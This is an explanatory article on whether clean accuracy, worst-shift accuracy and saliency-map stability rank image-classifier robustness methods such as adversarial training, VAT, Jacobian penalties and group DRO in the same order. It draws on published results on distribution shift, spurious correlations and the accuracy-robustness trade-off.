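# Whether clean accuracy, worst-shift accuracy and saliency stability rank robustness methods consistently

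## What do the three scores measure?

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as "pneumonia" or "healthy" for a chest X-ray. Most classifiers today are neural networks. Developers train them on labelled examples, adjusting their internal weights to lower a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. They then measure the network's performance on a test set of labelled images not used in training. The test images usually come from the same source as the training images, so the test is a poor guide to how well the network performs when the inputs change.

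A shift is a change in the inputs between training and use, such as a different scanner at a hospital, a dirty lens, or a different mix of patients in a new region. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) separates synthetic shifts, which alter existing images, from natural shifts, which consist of unmodified images gathered in a different way. Its synthetic shifts include 38 corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression. Its natural shifts include neighbouring video frames and a newly collected version of the test set for ImageNet, a large photograph collection used in much of this research.

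A robustness method is a way of training meant to keep a model accurate under such changes. Researchers compare it with a baseline, which is the same network trained on the task loss alone. Each training variant in the comparison is called an arm. They score the arms mainly on accuracy on ordinary test images, accuracy under the worst of a set of shifts, and the stability of saliency maps, which are pictures of the pixels that seem to have mattered to the model's output. The same arm can rank first on one score and last on another.

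### How the main robustness methods work

The simplest method is data augmentation: add altered copies of the training images, noisy or blurred or recoloured, and keep the labels.

Adversarial training chooses the alterations to do as much damage as possible. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over weights θ of the average of [ max over allowed changes δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

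Here L is the loss on image x with correct label y, and "allowed" usually means that no pixel may change by more than a small fixed amount. Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a neural network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack computes how the loss depends on each pixel, changes every pixel by a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any pixel that has left the allowed range, and repeats. The network then trains on the altered image with the original label.

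Virtual adversarial training (VAT) also searches for a worst small change, but it looks for the one that most alters the model's own predicted probabilities (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017, *Virtual Adversarial Training*). It then adds the size of that alteration to the loss. This penalty compares the model's outputs before and after the change, so it needs no correct label and VAT can also use unlabelled images.

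Jacobian penalties do not require the search. A network's Jacobian is the table of its derivatives, which measure how much each output changes per unit of change in each input pixel. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, add the sum of the squared derivatives of the class scores to the loss. Computing every derivative takes one backward pass per class, so they estimate the sum from random combinations of the scores. Training a small digit classifier with this estimate took about 30% longer.

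*The Matching Principle* (Rajput, 2026) applies the penalty one stage earlier, to the internal features from which the last part of the network computes its prediction. The penalty is meant to reduce embedding drift, the average squared distance that the features move when the input is perturbed. For a small perturbation Δ, the features move by roughly the Jacobian times Δ, so small derivatives mean small drift. The penalty can apply equally to all directions of input change or only to some of them. Rajput proves that, in a linear setting, a penalty of weight λ divides the drift along a direction by (1 + 2λc)², where c is how strongly the penalty weights that direction. If c is zero, the drift along that direction does not change, however large λ becomes.

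Group-reweighted training requires a subgroup label for each training example. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) study group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the highest group loss instead of the average loss. On its own, group DRO can bring no improvement, because a large network fits every training image and its training loss is therefore near zero in every group. In their experiment on celebrity faces, group DRO and ordinary training both reached 41.1% accuracy on the hardest group. With a strong penalty on large weights, which stops the network from fitting the training set perfectly, group DRO reached 86.7%.

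### Clean accuracy and accuracy at its worst

Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on unaltered test data from the training distribution. It is distinct from accuracy on corrupted images and accuracy on adversarially perturbed images. *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (Spratling, 2023) lists these three kinds of test data for images from classes the model was trained on.

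Worst-shift accuracy needs a list of shifts. The experimenter applies each shift on the list to the test set (or swaps in a test set that already has it), measures accuracy under each, and keeps the lowest figure:

worst-shift accuracy = min over shifts s on the list of accuracy under s

Worst-shift accuracy keeps only the lowest accuracy across a list of shifts. A model with 80% under noise, 75% under fog and 60% under blur scores 60%, and so does a model with 60% under all three. Adding a shift to the list can lower the score but never raise it, so a worst-shift figure means little without its list. The score also uses the same shift for every test image, whereas PGD, an adversarial attack, searches for the worst change to each image separately. Accuracy under attack is therefore usually much lower than accuracy under corruption, and the score for a list that mixes the two may well reflect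 only the attack.

Worst-shift accuracy measures how accurate a model is under shift, not how much accuracy it loses. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model with 80% accuracy on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, and another with 90% and 76%. The second model leads by one point on worst-shift accuracy, but they would call the first more robust because it loses 5 points rather than 14. Worst-shift accuracy is the better guide for choosing which of the two to deploy under that shift. The loss, with an allowance for clean accuracy, is more useful for judging whether a training method did anything beyond producing a better classifier.

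Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy across subgroups of the data, rather than across a list of shifts. The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues built by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training set appear over water, and only 56 of its 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. A network with ordinary training got 97.3% of test images right on average and 60.0% in its worst group. Group DRO with a strong weight penalty scored 0.7 points lower on average, at 96.6%, but almost 25 points higher in its worst group, at 84.6%.

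Worst-group accuracy is a special case of worst-shift accuracy in which the shifts are all possible changes to the mix of groups between training and use. Accuracy on any mix is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them, and it equals the lowest when the mix consists entirely of the worst group. Worst-group accuracy does not measure performance under blur, noise or a new scanner.

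### Saliency maps and their stability

A saliency map gives each pixel a score meant to reflect how much that pixel mattered to the model's output. Many different procedures, called attribution methods, compute these maps.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced the gradient map, which plots the absolute value of the derivative of one class's score with respect to each pixel. A single backward pass computes all the derivatives, and for a colour image the map shows the largest absolute value across the colour channels. A bright pixel is one where a small change would move the class score a lot. Hoffman and colleagues penalise these same derivatives, which form one row of the Jacobian per class. Their penalty makes the derivatives smaller, but that does not necessarily stabilise the map, because halving every value leaves the pattern unchanged.

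Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), works further inside the network. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of coarse grids, each of which responds to a visual pattern and records roughly where it occurs in the image. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score over it, sums the weighted grids, and sets negative totals to zero. The result is a soft blob over a region of the image. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) notes that the grid has only 7 by 7 cells in ResNet-50, a common network.

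Saliency stability is the similarity between the saliency map of an image and that of a slightly changed copy. One measure is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the two maps rise and fall together across the pixels and near 0 when they are unrelated. One stricter formal measure is the largest distance between the two maps that any small perturbation can produce. Li and colleagues argue for stability with the example of a self-driving car that explains its decisions to its passengers. If the explanation changes completely within seconds while nothing visible has changed on the road, the passengers get confused and stop trusting the car.

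Clean accuracy measures whether the model is right, worst-shift accuracy whether it remains right under the worst shift, and saliency stability whether its apparent reasons stay the same. These reasons are only apparent because a saliency map can misrepresent the model. Li and colleagues tested for this by starting from a blurred image and restoring pixels in the map's order of importance. If the map is faithful, the class probability should rise early. Grad-CAM did well on this test, and the plain gradient map was among the worst. None of their seven attribution methods was best on all five properties they examined. A stability score therefore depends on the attribution method as well as the model.

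Saliency stability, the third score, does not depend on the correct label. Simonyan and colleagues computed each map for the class the network ranked highest, whether or not it was correct, and comparing two maps doesn't use the label either. An inaccurate model can therefore get a perfect score. Suppose a linear classifier for ten equally common classes has such a large constant added to one class score that it always predicts that class. The map is computed from the derivative of that score, which is the same vector of weights for every image. An image and its perturbed copy therefore have identical maps, so stability is at its maximum while accuracy is 10%. Conversely, a model can label both images correctly while its map shifts from one part of the image to another.

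### What "rank consistently" can mean

Each score puts the methods in an order, and the question is how far the orders match. Here are three methods with invented scores.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Worst-shift accuracy | Saliency stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 0.70 |
| B | 93% | 75% | 0.60 |
| C | 91% | 70% | 0.55 |

In the loosest sense, the scores are consistent if they all have the same winner, which is enough for someone who will deploy only one model. The scores in the table don't meet this standard, since A wins on clean accuracy and stability and B wins under shift. A stricter standard is that every score gives the same full order. Another is that no pair of methods is reversed from one score to another. These two standards differ only when there are ties. If two methods tie on one score and differ on another, the orders are not identical, but no pair is reversed.

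Kendall's tau turns the pairwise comparison into a number:

tau = (agreeing pairs − reversed pairs) / all pairs

Tau runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the exact reverse. Clean accuracy ranks the invented methods A, B, C, and worst-shift accuracy ranks them B, C, A. One of the three pairs (B–C) keeps its order and two (A–B and A–C) are reversed, so tau is (1 − 2)/3, or about −0.33. Clean accuracy and stability give the same order, so their tau is 1.

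Two scores can have a high tau and still rank different methods first. Ten methods make 45 pairs, so if two rankings differ only in the order of the top two methods, tau is (44 − 1)/45, or about 0.96. Somebody choosing a single model would still get a different answer from each score. Tau is also coarse when there are few methods. With three methods and no ties, it can only be 1, 0.33, −0.33 or −1.

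The Pareto front compares methods without choosing one of these orders. A method is on the front if no other method does at least as well on every score and better on at least one. In the invented table, B beats C on all three scores, so C is off the front however the scores are weighted. A and B are both on it, and choosing between them requires a judgement about how much each score matters, which a rule for combining scores can express.

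Training methods can be harder to narrow down in real experiments. Rajput used four methods to train a ResNet-18 network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, ran each once, and reported these figures (higher is better in every column).

| Arm | Clean accuracy | Worst-shift accuracy | Saliency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90.71% | 62.50% | 0.657 |
| VAT | 92.55% | 81.65% | 0.611 |
| Jacobian recipe, feature penalty off | 90.22% | 66.91% | 0.643 |
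| Jacobian recipe, feature penalty on | 89.10% | 69.23% | 0.628 |

VAT ranks first on both accuracies and last on saliency, where the untouched baseline ranks first. Worst-shift accuracy and the saliency score order all six pairs of arms oppositely, so their tau is −1. Clean accuracy has a tau of 0 with each of the other two scores. With only four arms, two random orders would be exact opposites one time in 24. Each arm was also run only once, so the half-point gap in clean accuracy between the baseline and the third arm could easily reverse. The 19-point gap between VAT and the baseline under shift looks much less likely to reverse. Taken at face value, the figures put all four arms on the Pareto front, though the baseline is there only because of its saliency score.

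## Does higher clean accuracy bring higher accuracy under shift?

Among models with ordinary training, higher clean accuracy usually brings higher accuracy under natural shifts. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. For each natural shift, they plotted accuracy on the shifted test set against accuracy on the standard one. The 78 models without a robustness method lay close to a rising line. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, the line had an r² of 1.00, rounded to two decimals (r² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for). It was 0.95 on ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes, and 0.83 on YTBB-Robust, a small set of video frames whose categories fit ImageNet's poorly. All the models lost accuracy on ImageNetV2, but their order barely changed.

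The line is straight only after Taori and colleagues convert each accuracy to the logarithm of its odds, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. If the line then has a slope of 1, the shift divides every model's odds by the same number. If that number is 3, a model with 90% clean accuracy (odds of 9 to 1) has odds of 3 to 1 under the shift, or 75% accuracy. A model with 80% clean accuracy (odds of 4 to 1) has odds of 4 to 3, or 57% accuracy.

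### Effective and relative robustness

To separate what a robustness method adds from the effect of clean accuracy, Taori and colleagues fit the line to the ordinary models and measure how far above it a new model lies:

effective robustness = accuracy under shift − accuracy that the line predicts from the model's clean accuracy

An ordinary model scores about zero. The score has a weakness, because a method can raise it while making the model worse on both test sets. Taori and colleagues add a direct comparison with the same model trained without the method:

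relative robustness = accuracy under shift with the method − accuracy under shift without it

The table below applies both formulas to invented figures, using a shift that divides the odds by 3.

| Arm | Clean accuracy | Line predicts | Measured under shift | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90% | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| P | 80% | 57% | 70% | +13 | −5 |
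| Q | 92.3% | 80% | 80% | 0 | +5 |
| R | 88% | 71% | 78% | +7 | +3 |

Method P has the highest effective robustness in the table and the lowest accuracy under shift. Its effective robustness is high because its clean accuracy is 10 points below the baseline's, which lowers the line's prediction by 18 points, while its measured accuracy under shift is only 5 points lower. The baseline is more accurate than P on both test sets, so it is the better model to deploy. Q is more accurate than the baseline under shift, but only by as much as its higher clean accuracy predicts, and a larger network might achieve the same gain. Only R is more accurate under shift than the baseline and more accurate than its own clean accuracy predicts. Taori and colleagues ask that a useful method meet both conditions, since a method can meet one without the other, as P and Q do.

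Adversarial training produced P's pattern on real images. ImageNet-Vid-Robust contains short runs of video frames that look alike to people, and a model's shifted accuracy is its accuracy on the worst frame near each chosen frame. The adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness. Those built on ResNet-50 averaged −8.5 points of relative robustness, so the ordinary ResNet-50 was more accurate on the worst frames than they were on average. On YTBB-Robust, effective robustness averaged +4.9 points and relative robustness averaged −0.7.

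The robustness methods in the study helped little with shifts between datasets. The main exceptions were models with far more training data, and their gains were small and uneven. An EfficientNet-L2 that used a Google collection of 300 million images cut the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5, but a ResNet-101 trained on the same collection had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. Taori and colleagues also shrank the ImageNet training set by factors from 2 to 32. This lowered clean accuracy, but the models stayed on the same line relating clean accuracy to ImageNetV2 accuracy, so the amount of ImageNet training data did not affect effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

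One adversarially trained model with an added denoising step showed R's pattern on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Its effective robustness was 22.7 points and its relative robustness was 5.7. Even in this case, most of the effective robustness came without a matching gain in accuracy under shift.

### The line beyond ImageNet

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same regularity in more than 3,000 trained models and several other image tasks. They used the probit scale, a close relative of log odds based on the bell curve. Some of their fits were these:

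| Training data | Shifted test set | R² of the line | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat collection | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, same labels, different source | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | Cameras at new locations | 0.881 | 66 |
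| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Cameras at new locations | 0.536 | 63 |

The satellite result is the most relevant to worst-case scores because it uses accuracy in the region where the model did worst. Clean accuracy still closely predicted accuracy there.

Miller and colleagues also varied network size, weight penalties, training time and the amount of training data. On CIFAR-10.2, each change only moved models along the line. Methods much older than deep learning, such as nearest neighbours, also lay on it.

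A simple model shows how such a line can arise. Take two classes whose examples form round, bell-shaped clouds, with centres at μ and −μ and spread σ. A linear classifier splits the space with a flat boundary at right angles to its weight vector θ. Its accuracy depends only on how many spreads lie between a cloud's centre and the boundary:

m = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖), and clean accuracy = Φ(m)

Here Φ is the cumulative bell curve, so the probit scale simply recovers m. Now let the shift multiply the centres by α, push them a distance β in a direction Δ, and multiply the spread by γ. The new distance is

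m′ = (α/γ)·m + (β/γσ)·(θ·Δ/‖θ‖)

If Δ is a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, it is almost at right angles to θ, and the last term nearly vanishes, leaving a straight line with slope α/γ. With a slope of 0.7, a classifier with 95% clean accuracy gets 87.5% under the shift, and one with 90% gets 81.5%. The shift affects all classifiers in the same way, so their ranking stays the same.

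The line can also fail if the direction of the shift is related to the directions on which the classifiers rely, because the last term is then no longer small. An adversary who knows the classifiers can choose Δ to reduce some classifiers' accuracy more than others'. Pretraining on outside data can give a model information about the shift, which would lift that model above the line.

How closely accuracy under shift follows clean accuracy also depends on whether the shift changes the shape of the data's distribution. Miller and colleagues found one of the weakest linear fits between the two accuracies on CIFAR-10 images with plain Gaussian noise, where R² was 0.44. Natural images vary far more in some directions than in others, while plain noise adds equal variation in every direction. When they gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images, R² rose to 0.93.

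Their most serious exception was Camelyon17, where the model must detect tumours in microscope images of tissue from breast cancer patients. The shift is to a hospital absent from the training set, with different staining and imaging. Models with 95% clean accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% at the new hospital, so clean accuracy was almost no help in choosing a model to use there. Strong data augmentation narrowed this range but did not eliminate it.

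### When the line breaks or slopes down

Accuracy under shift can fall as clean accuracy rises when the training data contain a spurious feature, which predicts the label there for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. A large shift alone is not enough to cause this downward slope.

ColoredMNIST is a standard artificial dataset of handwritten digits whose colour correlates with the label. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes a version in which this correlation is strong in two sets of images and reversed in a third. Models trained on the first two sets did well on them and poorly on the third.

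The arithmetic is short. Suppose the digit's shape gives the right label 75% of the time everywhere, while colour gives it 90% of the time in training and 10% after the shift. A model follows colour on a share c of images, chosen at random, and shape on the rest:

clean accuracy = 75% + 15c points

accuracy under shift = 75% − 65c points

A model that ignores colour gets 75% on both the clean and shifted tests. One that follows colour half the time gets 82.5% on the clean test and 42.5% on the shifted test, and one that always follows it gets 90% and 10%. Each additional point of clean accuracy comes with a loss of more than four points under the shift, so ranking any set of these models by clean accuracy gives the reverse of their ranking under the shift.

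The line slopes down once colour, the spurious feature, becomes less reliable than the lasting feature, even if colour doesn't reverse its meaning. If colour is right a share q of the time after the shift, accuracy under shift changes by q − 75% as c goes from 0 to 1. At q = 85%, following colour still helps and the line slopes up, though less steeply. At q = 70%, it slopes down, even though colour is still much better than guessing.

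The size of a shift is a poor guide to whether rankings will hold, because different kinds of shift affect models differently. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) uses a distinction from earlier benchmark work between diversity shift and correlation shift. In a diversity shift, the test images come from a region that the training data did not cover, but the labelling process stays the same. In a correlation shift, a spurious link between a feature and the label weakens or reverses. A new kind of camera may lower every model's accuracy without giving an advantage to those that do not use the background, whereas reversing the link between background and label specifically hurts the accuracy of models that rely on it.

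Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found the downward pattern in Camelyon17. They took ten DenseNet-121 networks with different pretraining seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, for one to ten passes through the data. Within most networks, further training raised clean accuracy a little and lowered accuracy at the new hospital. They then trained sets of 24 last layers with a penalty that made each layer rely on different features. These layers covered a much wider range of clean accuracy, which made the downward slope obvious. In some panels, accuracy at the new hospital rose with clean accuracy up to a peak and then fell.

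Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed the pattern because of the models they chose. To test this, they kept only the models with ten passes of ordinary training and plotted all ten networks together. The slope disappeared, and the points formed a vertical band, with similar clean accuracies but very different accuracies under the shift. Choosing the final model by clean accuracy also hides the pattern, because it discards models with slightly lower clean accuracy but higher accuracy under the shift. The researchers tested five more datasets and found inverse relations of varying strength in four, including Waterbirds.

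It is hard to judge how much this weakens the case for the line. Ordinary training produced only narrow differences in clean accuracy on Camelyon17, and the clearest slopes came from a penalty designed to produce unusual models. But robustness methods are also designed to produce unusual models, so those slopes are more relevant to comparisons of robustness methods than of ordinary networks. Teney and colleagues say they cannot estimate how often inverse relations occur.

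Clean and shifted accuracy can rise together even when the training data contain a spurious feature. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world correlated with the label. With correct labels, the two accuracies rose together. When the researchers corrupted the labels with probability 0.5 and trained the networks until they fitted every training label, networks with higher clean accuracy tended to have lower shifted accuracy. Among networks that did not fit the training labels perfectly, the relation was weaker but still positive. On ColoredMNIST, the relation also changed from positive to negative as the researchers added label noise.

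Their explanation is that a network cannot memorise a wrong label using the features that give the right one, so it has to put weight on nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. Those weights do limited harm on ordinary test data, but a shift in the nuisance features can make many of them count against the correct answer at once. With n such weights, each at least τ in size, their average combined effect grows in proportion to n, while the random variation around it grows only with the square root of n. For large n, the combined effect exceeds the margin by which the classifier was right.

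When some training labels are wrong, more data can raise clean accuracy but lower accuracy under shift. Sanyal and colleagues simulated a task with 300 features, only one of them useful, and 20% wrong labels in the default setting. As the training set grew, the model had more wrong labels to memorise and put more weight on nuisance features. Clean accuracy rose while shifted accuracy fell, but without label noise both rose. The inverse result therefore depends on memorised errors and on a shift that opposes the weights used to memorise them. In the satellite experiment, stopping training earlier removed the inverse result.

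Accuracy averaged over all test images can also hide subsets on which models with higher clean accuracy tend to do worse under shift. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to detect any abnormality in chest X-rays, using images from four collections, and tested them on a fifth. Across the models, clean and shifted accuracy had a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then searched the 71,433 test images for a subset with the lowest possible correlation, and found one of 55,000 images (77%) on which it was −0.60.

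Both numbers can be correct because accuracy need not change equally on all images. If, as clean accuracy rises, accuracy under shift falls slowly on the 77% and rises more than three times as fast on the other 23%, it still rises overall. A hospital whose patients resemble the 77% could then be worse off with the top-ranked model.

Salaudeen and colleagues chose images with one group of models and measured the correlation with another, to guard against finding a bad subset merely by searching through enough of them. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so general difficulty does not explain the result. The chosen X-rays also contained more of one group of pleural conditions (68% against 61% in the full set). The search shows that such a mix of patients exists in the data, but not how often a real hospital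 has that mix. The result also varied by dataset. In PACS, which tests models trained on photographs and artwork on sketches, only about 6% of the images formed a subset with a clearly negative correlation.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which a shift reveals whether a model relies on spurious features. They show that the strong linear correlation between clean and shifted accuracy disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still show this correlation. On such datasets, ordinary training often gets the best shifted accuracy, but this is weak evidence against methods for removing spurious features, because using those features does not lower a model's accuracy there.

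Their conclusion is about what a benchmark can test, and developers may still face shifts that preserve the linear relationship between clean and shifted accuracy. A harsher shift also does not guarantee that specialised methods will do well. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, a 2021 comparison on medical data, ordinary training did worse than chance once the researchers reversed an extreme spurious correlation. The specialised methods did better than ordinary training, but remained far below a model trained without the spurious feature.

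### Adversarial perturbations

An adversary chooses the shift after seeing the model, so we can't assume that the shift affects all models alike. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a case in which high clean accuracy guarantees low accuracy under attack.

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. With p = 0.95, d = 100 and η = 0.3, the strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy. One weak feature alone gives about 62%, but the average of all 100 gives 99.87%, because their random errors cancel. A model trained only for clean accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

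The attacker may change each feature by up to 2η, which is 0.6. This is enough to move every weak feature's mean from ηy to −ηy, so the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class, and the accuracy of the classifier that averages them falls from 99.87% to 0.13%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.6 cannot flip its sign, and the classifier that uses only this feature stays at 95% accuracy.

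The bound covers every possible classifier, including ones that mix the features in complicated ways. If p is at least one half and clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

accuracy under attack ≤ δ · p/(1 − p)

For example, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy is wrong on only 1% of clean cases. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of clean cases, so when it disagrees with the overall evidence of the weak features, the classifier can follow it at most one time in five. After the attack, the weak features point the wrong way and the strong feature is right in 95% of cases. The classifier still follows the strong feature in at most one-fifth of those cases, so its accuracy under attack is at most 19%. Making its clean-data errors on other cases would not raise this limit. At 97% clean accuracy the limit is 57%, at 99.9% it is 1.9%, and at 95% it is 95%.

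The argument assumes a strong feature that is sometimes wrong, and weak features that improve clean accuracy but that the attacker can reverse. If the strong feature were always right (p = 1), a classifier could use it alone and make no errors, with or without the attack. Whether photographs have this structure is an empirical question.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) introduced a training method that makes the balance adjustable, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. Their method, TRADES, minimises

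average of [ L(f(x), y) + w · max over allowed changes δ of D(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

L is the ordinary loss, and D measures how far the predicted probabilities f move when the image changes by δ. Unlike Mądry's adversarial training, TRADES keeps the clean image in the loss and adds a penalty for inconsistency much like VAT's.

The weight w sets how heavily training penalizes inconsistency. At w = 0 the method is ordinary training. As w grows, relying on features that an attacker can easily move incurs a larger penalty, and in the model of Tsipras and colleagues the best classifier would shift from the weak features towards the strong one. If w is very large, training can favor a network that gives the same probabilities for every image, which is perfectly consistent but no better than guessing. Two researchers who both use TRADES can therefore rank it differently if they choose different values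 of w. In video anomaly detection, *FrameShield* (2025) reports slightly higher clean accuracy with TRADES than with standard adversarial training, but noticeably lower accuracy under PGD attack.

*FrameShield* calls the trade-off between accuracy and robustness an inherent characteristic of adversarial training. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that common image datasets do not require it. They measured the distance between images with different labels as the largest change in any one pixel. In datasets such as CIFAR-10, even the closest such images were more than twice the usual attack size apart. This means that no altered image within an attacker's reach could come from two images with different labels. Some classifier could therefore label every altered image correctly without losing clean accuracy.

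The separation shows that an accurate and robust classifier exists, but not that anyone can train one. Assigning each image the label of its nearest neighbour would work perfectly if the training set contained every possible photograph, but it contains very few of them. Yang and colleagues attribute the observed trade-off to training methods that either fail to make networks smooth enough around the data or make them smooth but leave them generalising poorly. On this view, both sides can be right. The trade-off is unavoidable in the model of Tsipras and colleagues because the classes overlap, while on photographs it persists because of how networks learn from limited data.

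Experiments with training settings show how uneven the trade-off is. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains each network on a mix of clean images and attacks of several sizes. A coefficient M sets how often training uses a clean image. These are its CIFAR-10 results, with an attack that may change each pixel by 8 of the 255 brightness levels:

| Network | M | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
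|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1 | 92.08% | 43.45% |
| ResNet-18 | 2 | 92.77% | 44.85% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 | 94.19% | 48.27% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 2 | 94.56% | 46.63% |

More clean training raised both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack for ResNet-18. For the larger WideResNet-28-10, it raised clean accuracy but lowered accuracy under attack. These differences within each network are small enough that another training run might change the results. The larger network scores higher than the smaller one on both measures with either amount of clean training, and by wider margins. Of the six pairs among the four models, five rank the same way on both measures, for a Kendall's tau of 0.67. The exception is the two WideResNets, which differ only in how much clean data they were trained on.

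Larger networks can thus improve both scores, and *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes an improvement in the trade-off between them to additional unlabelled data. Neither eliminates the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training compared with ordinary training at the same size. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust ImageNet models with ordinary models of the same architecture and found that the robust ones were 8.5 to 20 points lower in clean accuracy. Because 29 of the 30 robust models used no extra training data, the comparison does not show how much of that gap more data could close. In one CIFAR-10 setting, where the attack bound limits the overall size of the change instead of the change to each pixel, some robust models matched or exceeded the ordinary reference in clean accuracy.

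### When a clean ranking can stand in for a shift ranking

For ordinary networks facing a natural shift that doesn't reverse a spurious feature, clean accuracy is often enough to choose between models whose clean accuracies clearly differ. A high R² between clean and shifted accuracy comes from models with a wide range of accuracies, so it is weaker evidence about the order of two top models that differ by a few tenths of a point.

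A developer can check for the line between clean and shifted accuracy before having labels from the new setting. Two models agree on an image when they give it the same label, even if it is wrong. According to *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024), Baek and colleagues found that agreement under shift often follows a line when plotted against agreement on clean data, with about the same slope and position as the line for accuracy. The developer can plot the agreement line with unlabelled images from a new hospital. The survey warns that neither line holds under every shift. If all the models rely on the same spurious feature, they could agree on wrong answers.

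Robustness methods are harder to rank from clean accuracy because they are meant to change effective robustness, the part of shifted accuracy that clean accuracy does not predict. In the invented example where a shift divides the odds by 3, one point of clean accuracy near 90% corresponds to about two points under the shift. A method that trails by one point on clean data therefore leads under the shift if its effective robustness is more than about two points higher. The adversarially trained models on ImageNet-Vid-Robust had average effective robustness well above two points, but they had lost too much clean accuracy to come out ahead under the shift.

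In Rajput's chest X-ray experiment, by contrast, the Jacobian recipe with its feature penalty on had 1.6 points less clean accuracy than the baseline but 6.7 points more worst-shift accuracy. Any rising line through the baseline that relates clean to worst-shift accuracy would have predicted a loss in worst-shift accuracy. The exact effective robustness is unknown without a set of ordinary models to fit the line to, but a ranking by clean accuracy would have put that arm last.

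## How much does the ranking depend on the shifts chosen and on noise?

A method's worst-shift accuracy depends on which shifts the experimenter tests. Two sets of shifts can produce very different rankings of the same methods, even if every measurement is exact. In practice, measurements are also noisy because test sets are finite, training involves chance, and experimenters must choose how to tune each method and when to stop training it.

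### Different shifts favour different methods

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) tested the same training methods on several new collections of real images. These included ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, and StreetView StoreFronts, where the task is to identify a type of business from a picture of its shop front. The StoreFronts training images were taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019 with a new camera system. Each shifted test set has 10,000 images and changes only the camera, the year or the country.

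The methods in the table below all alter the training images. Speckle noise multiplies each pixel by a random factor, style transfer repaints the image in the style of an artwork, and AugMix combines simple random edits. DeepAugment passes the image through an image-processing network whose weights and signals have been randomly distorted. The accuracies are calculated from the error rates that Hendrycks and colleagues report.

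| Arm | ImageNet-R | Shop fronts in France |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 36.1% | 43.3% |
| Speckle noise | 37.9% | 42.6% |
| Style transfer | 41.5% | 40.7% |
| AugMix | 41.1% | 44.6% |
| DeepAugment | 42.2% | 40.9% |

DeepAugment ranks first on renditions but below the baseline on French shop fronts. Between these two shifts, three of the ten pairs of arms keep their order and seven reverse it, giving a Kendall's tau of −0.4. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that DeepAugment's alterations mainly stop a network from relying on texture. That helps with a painting of a dog, whose texture differs from a photograph's, but French shop fronts differ in their architecture.

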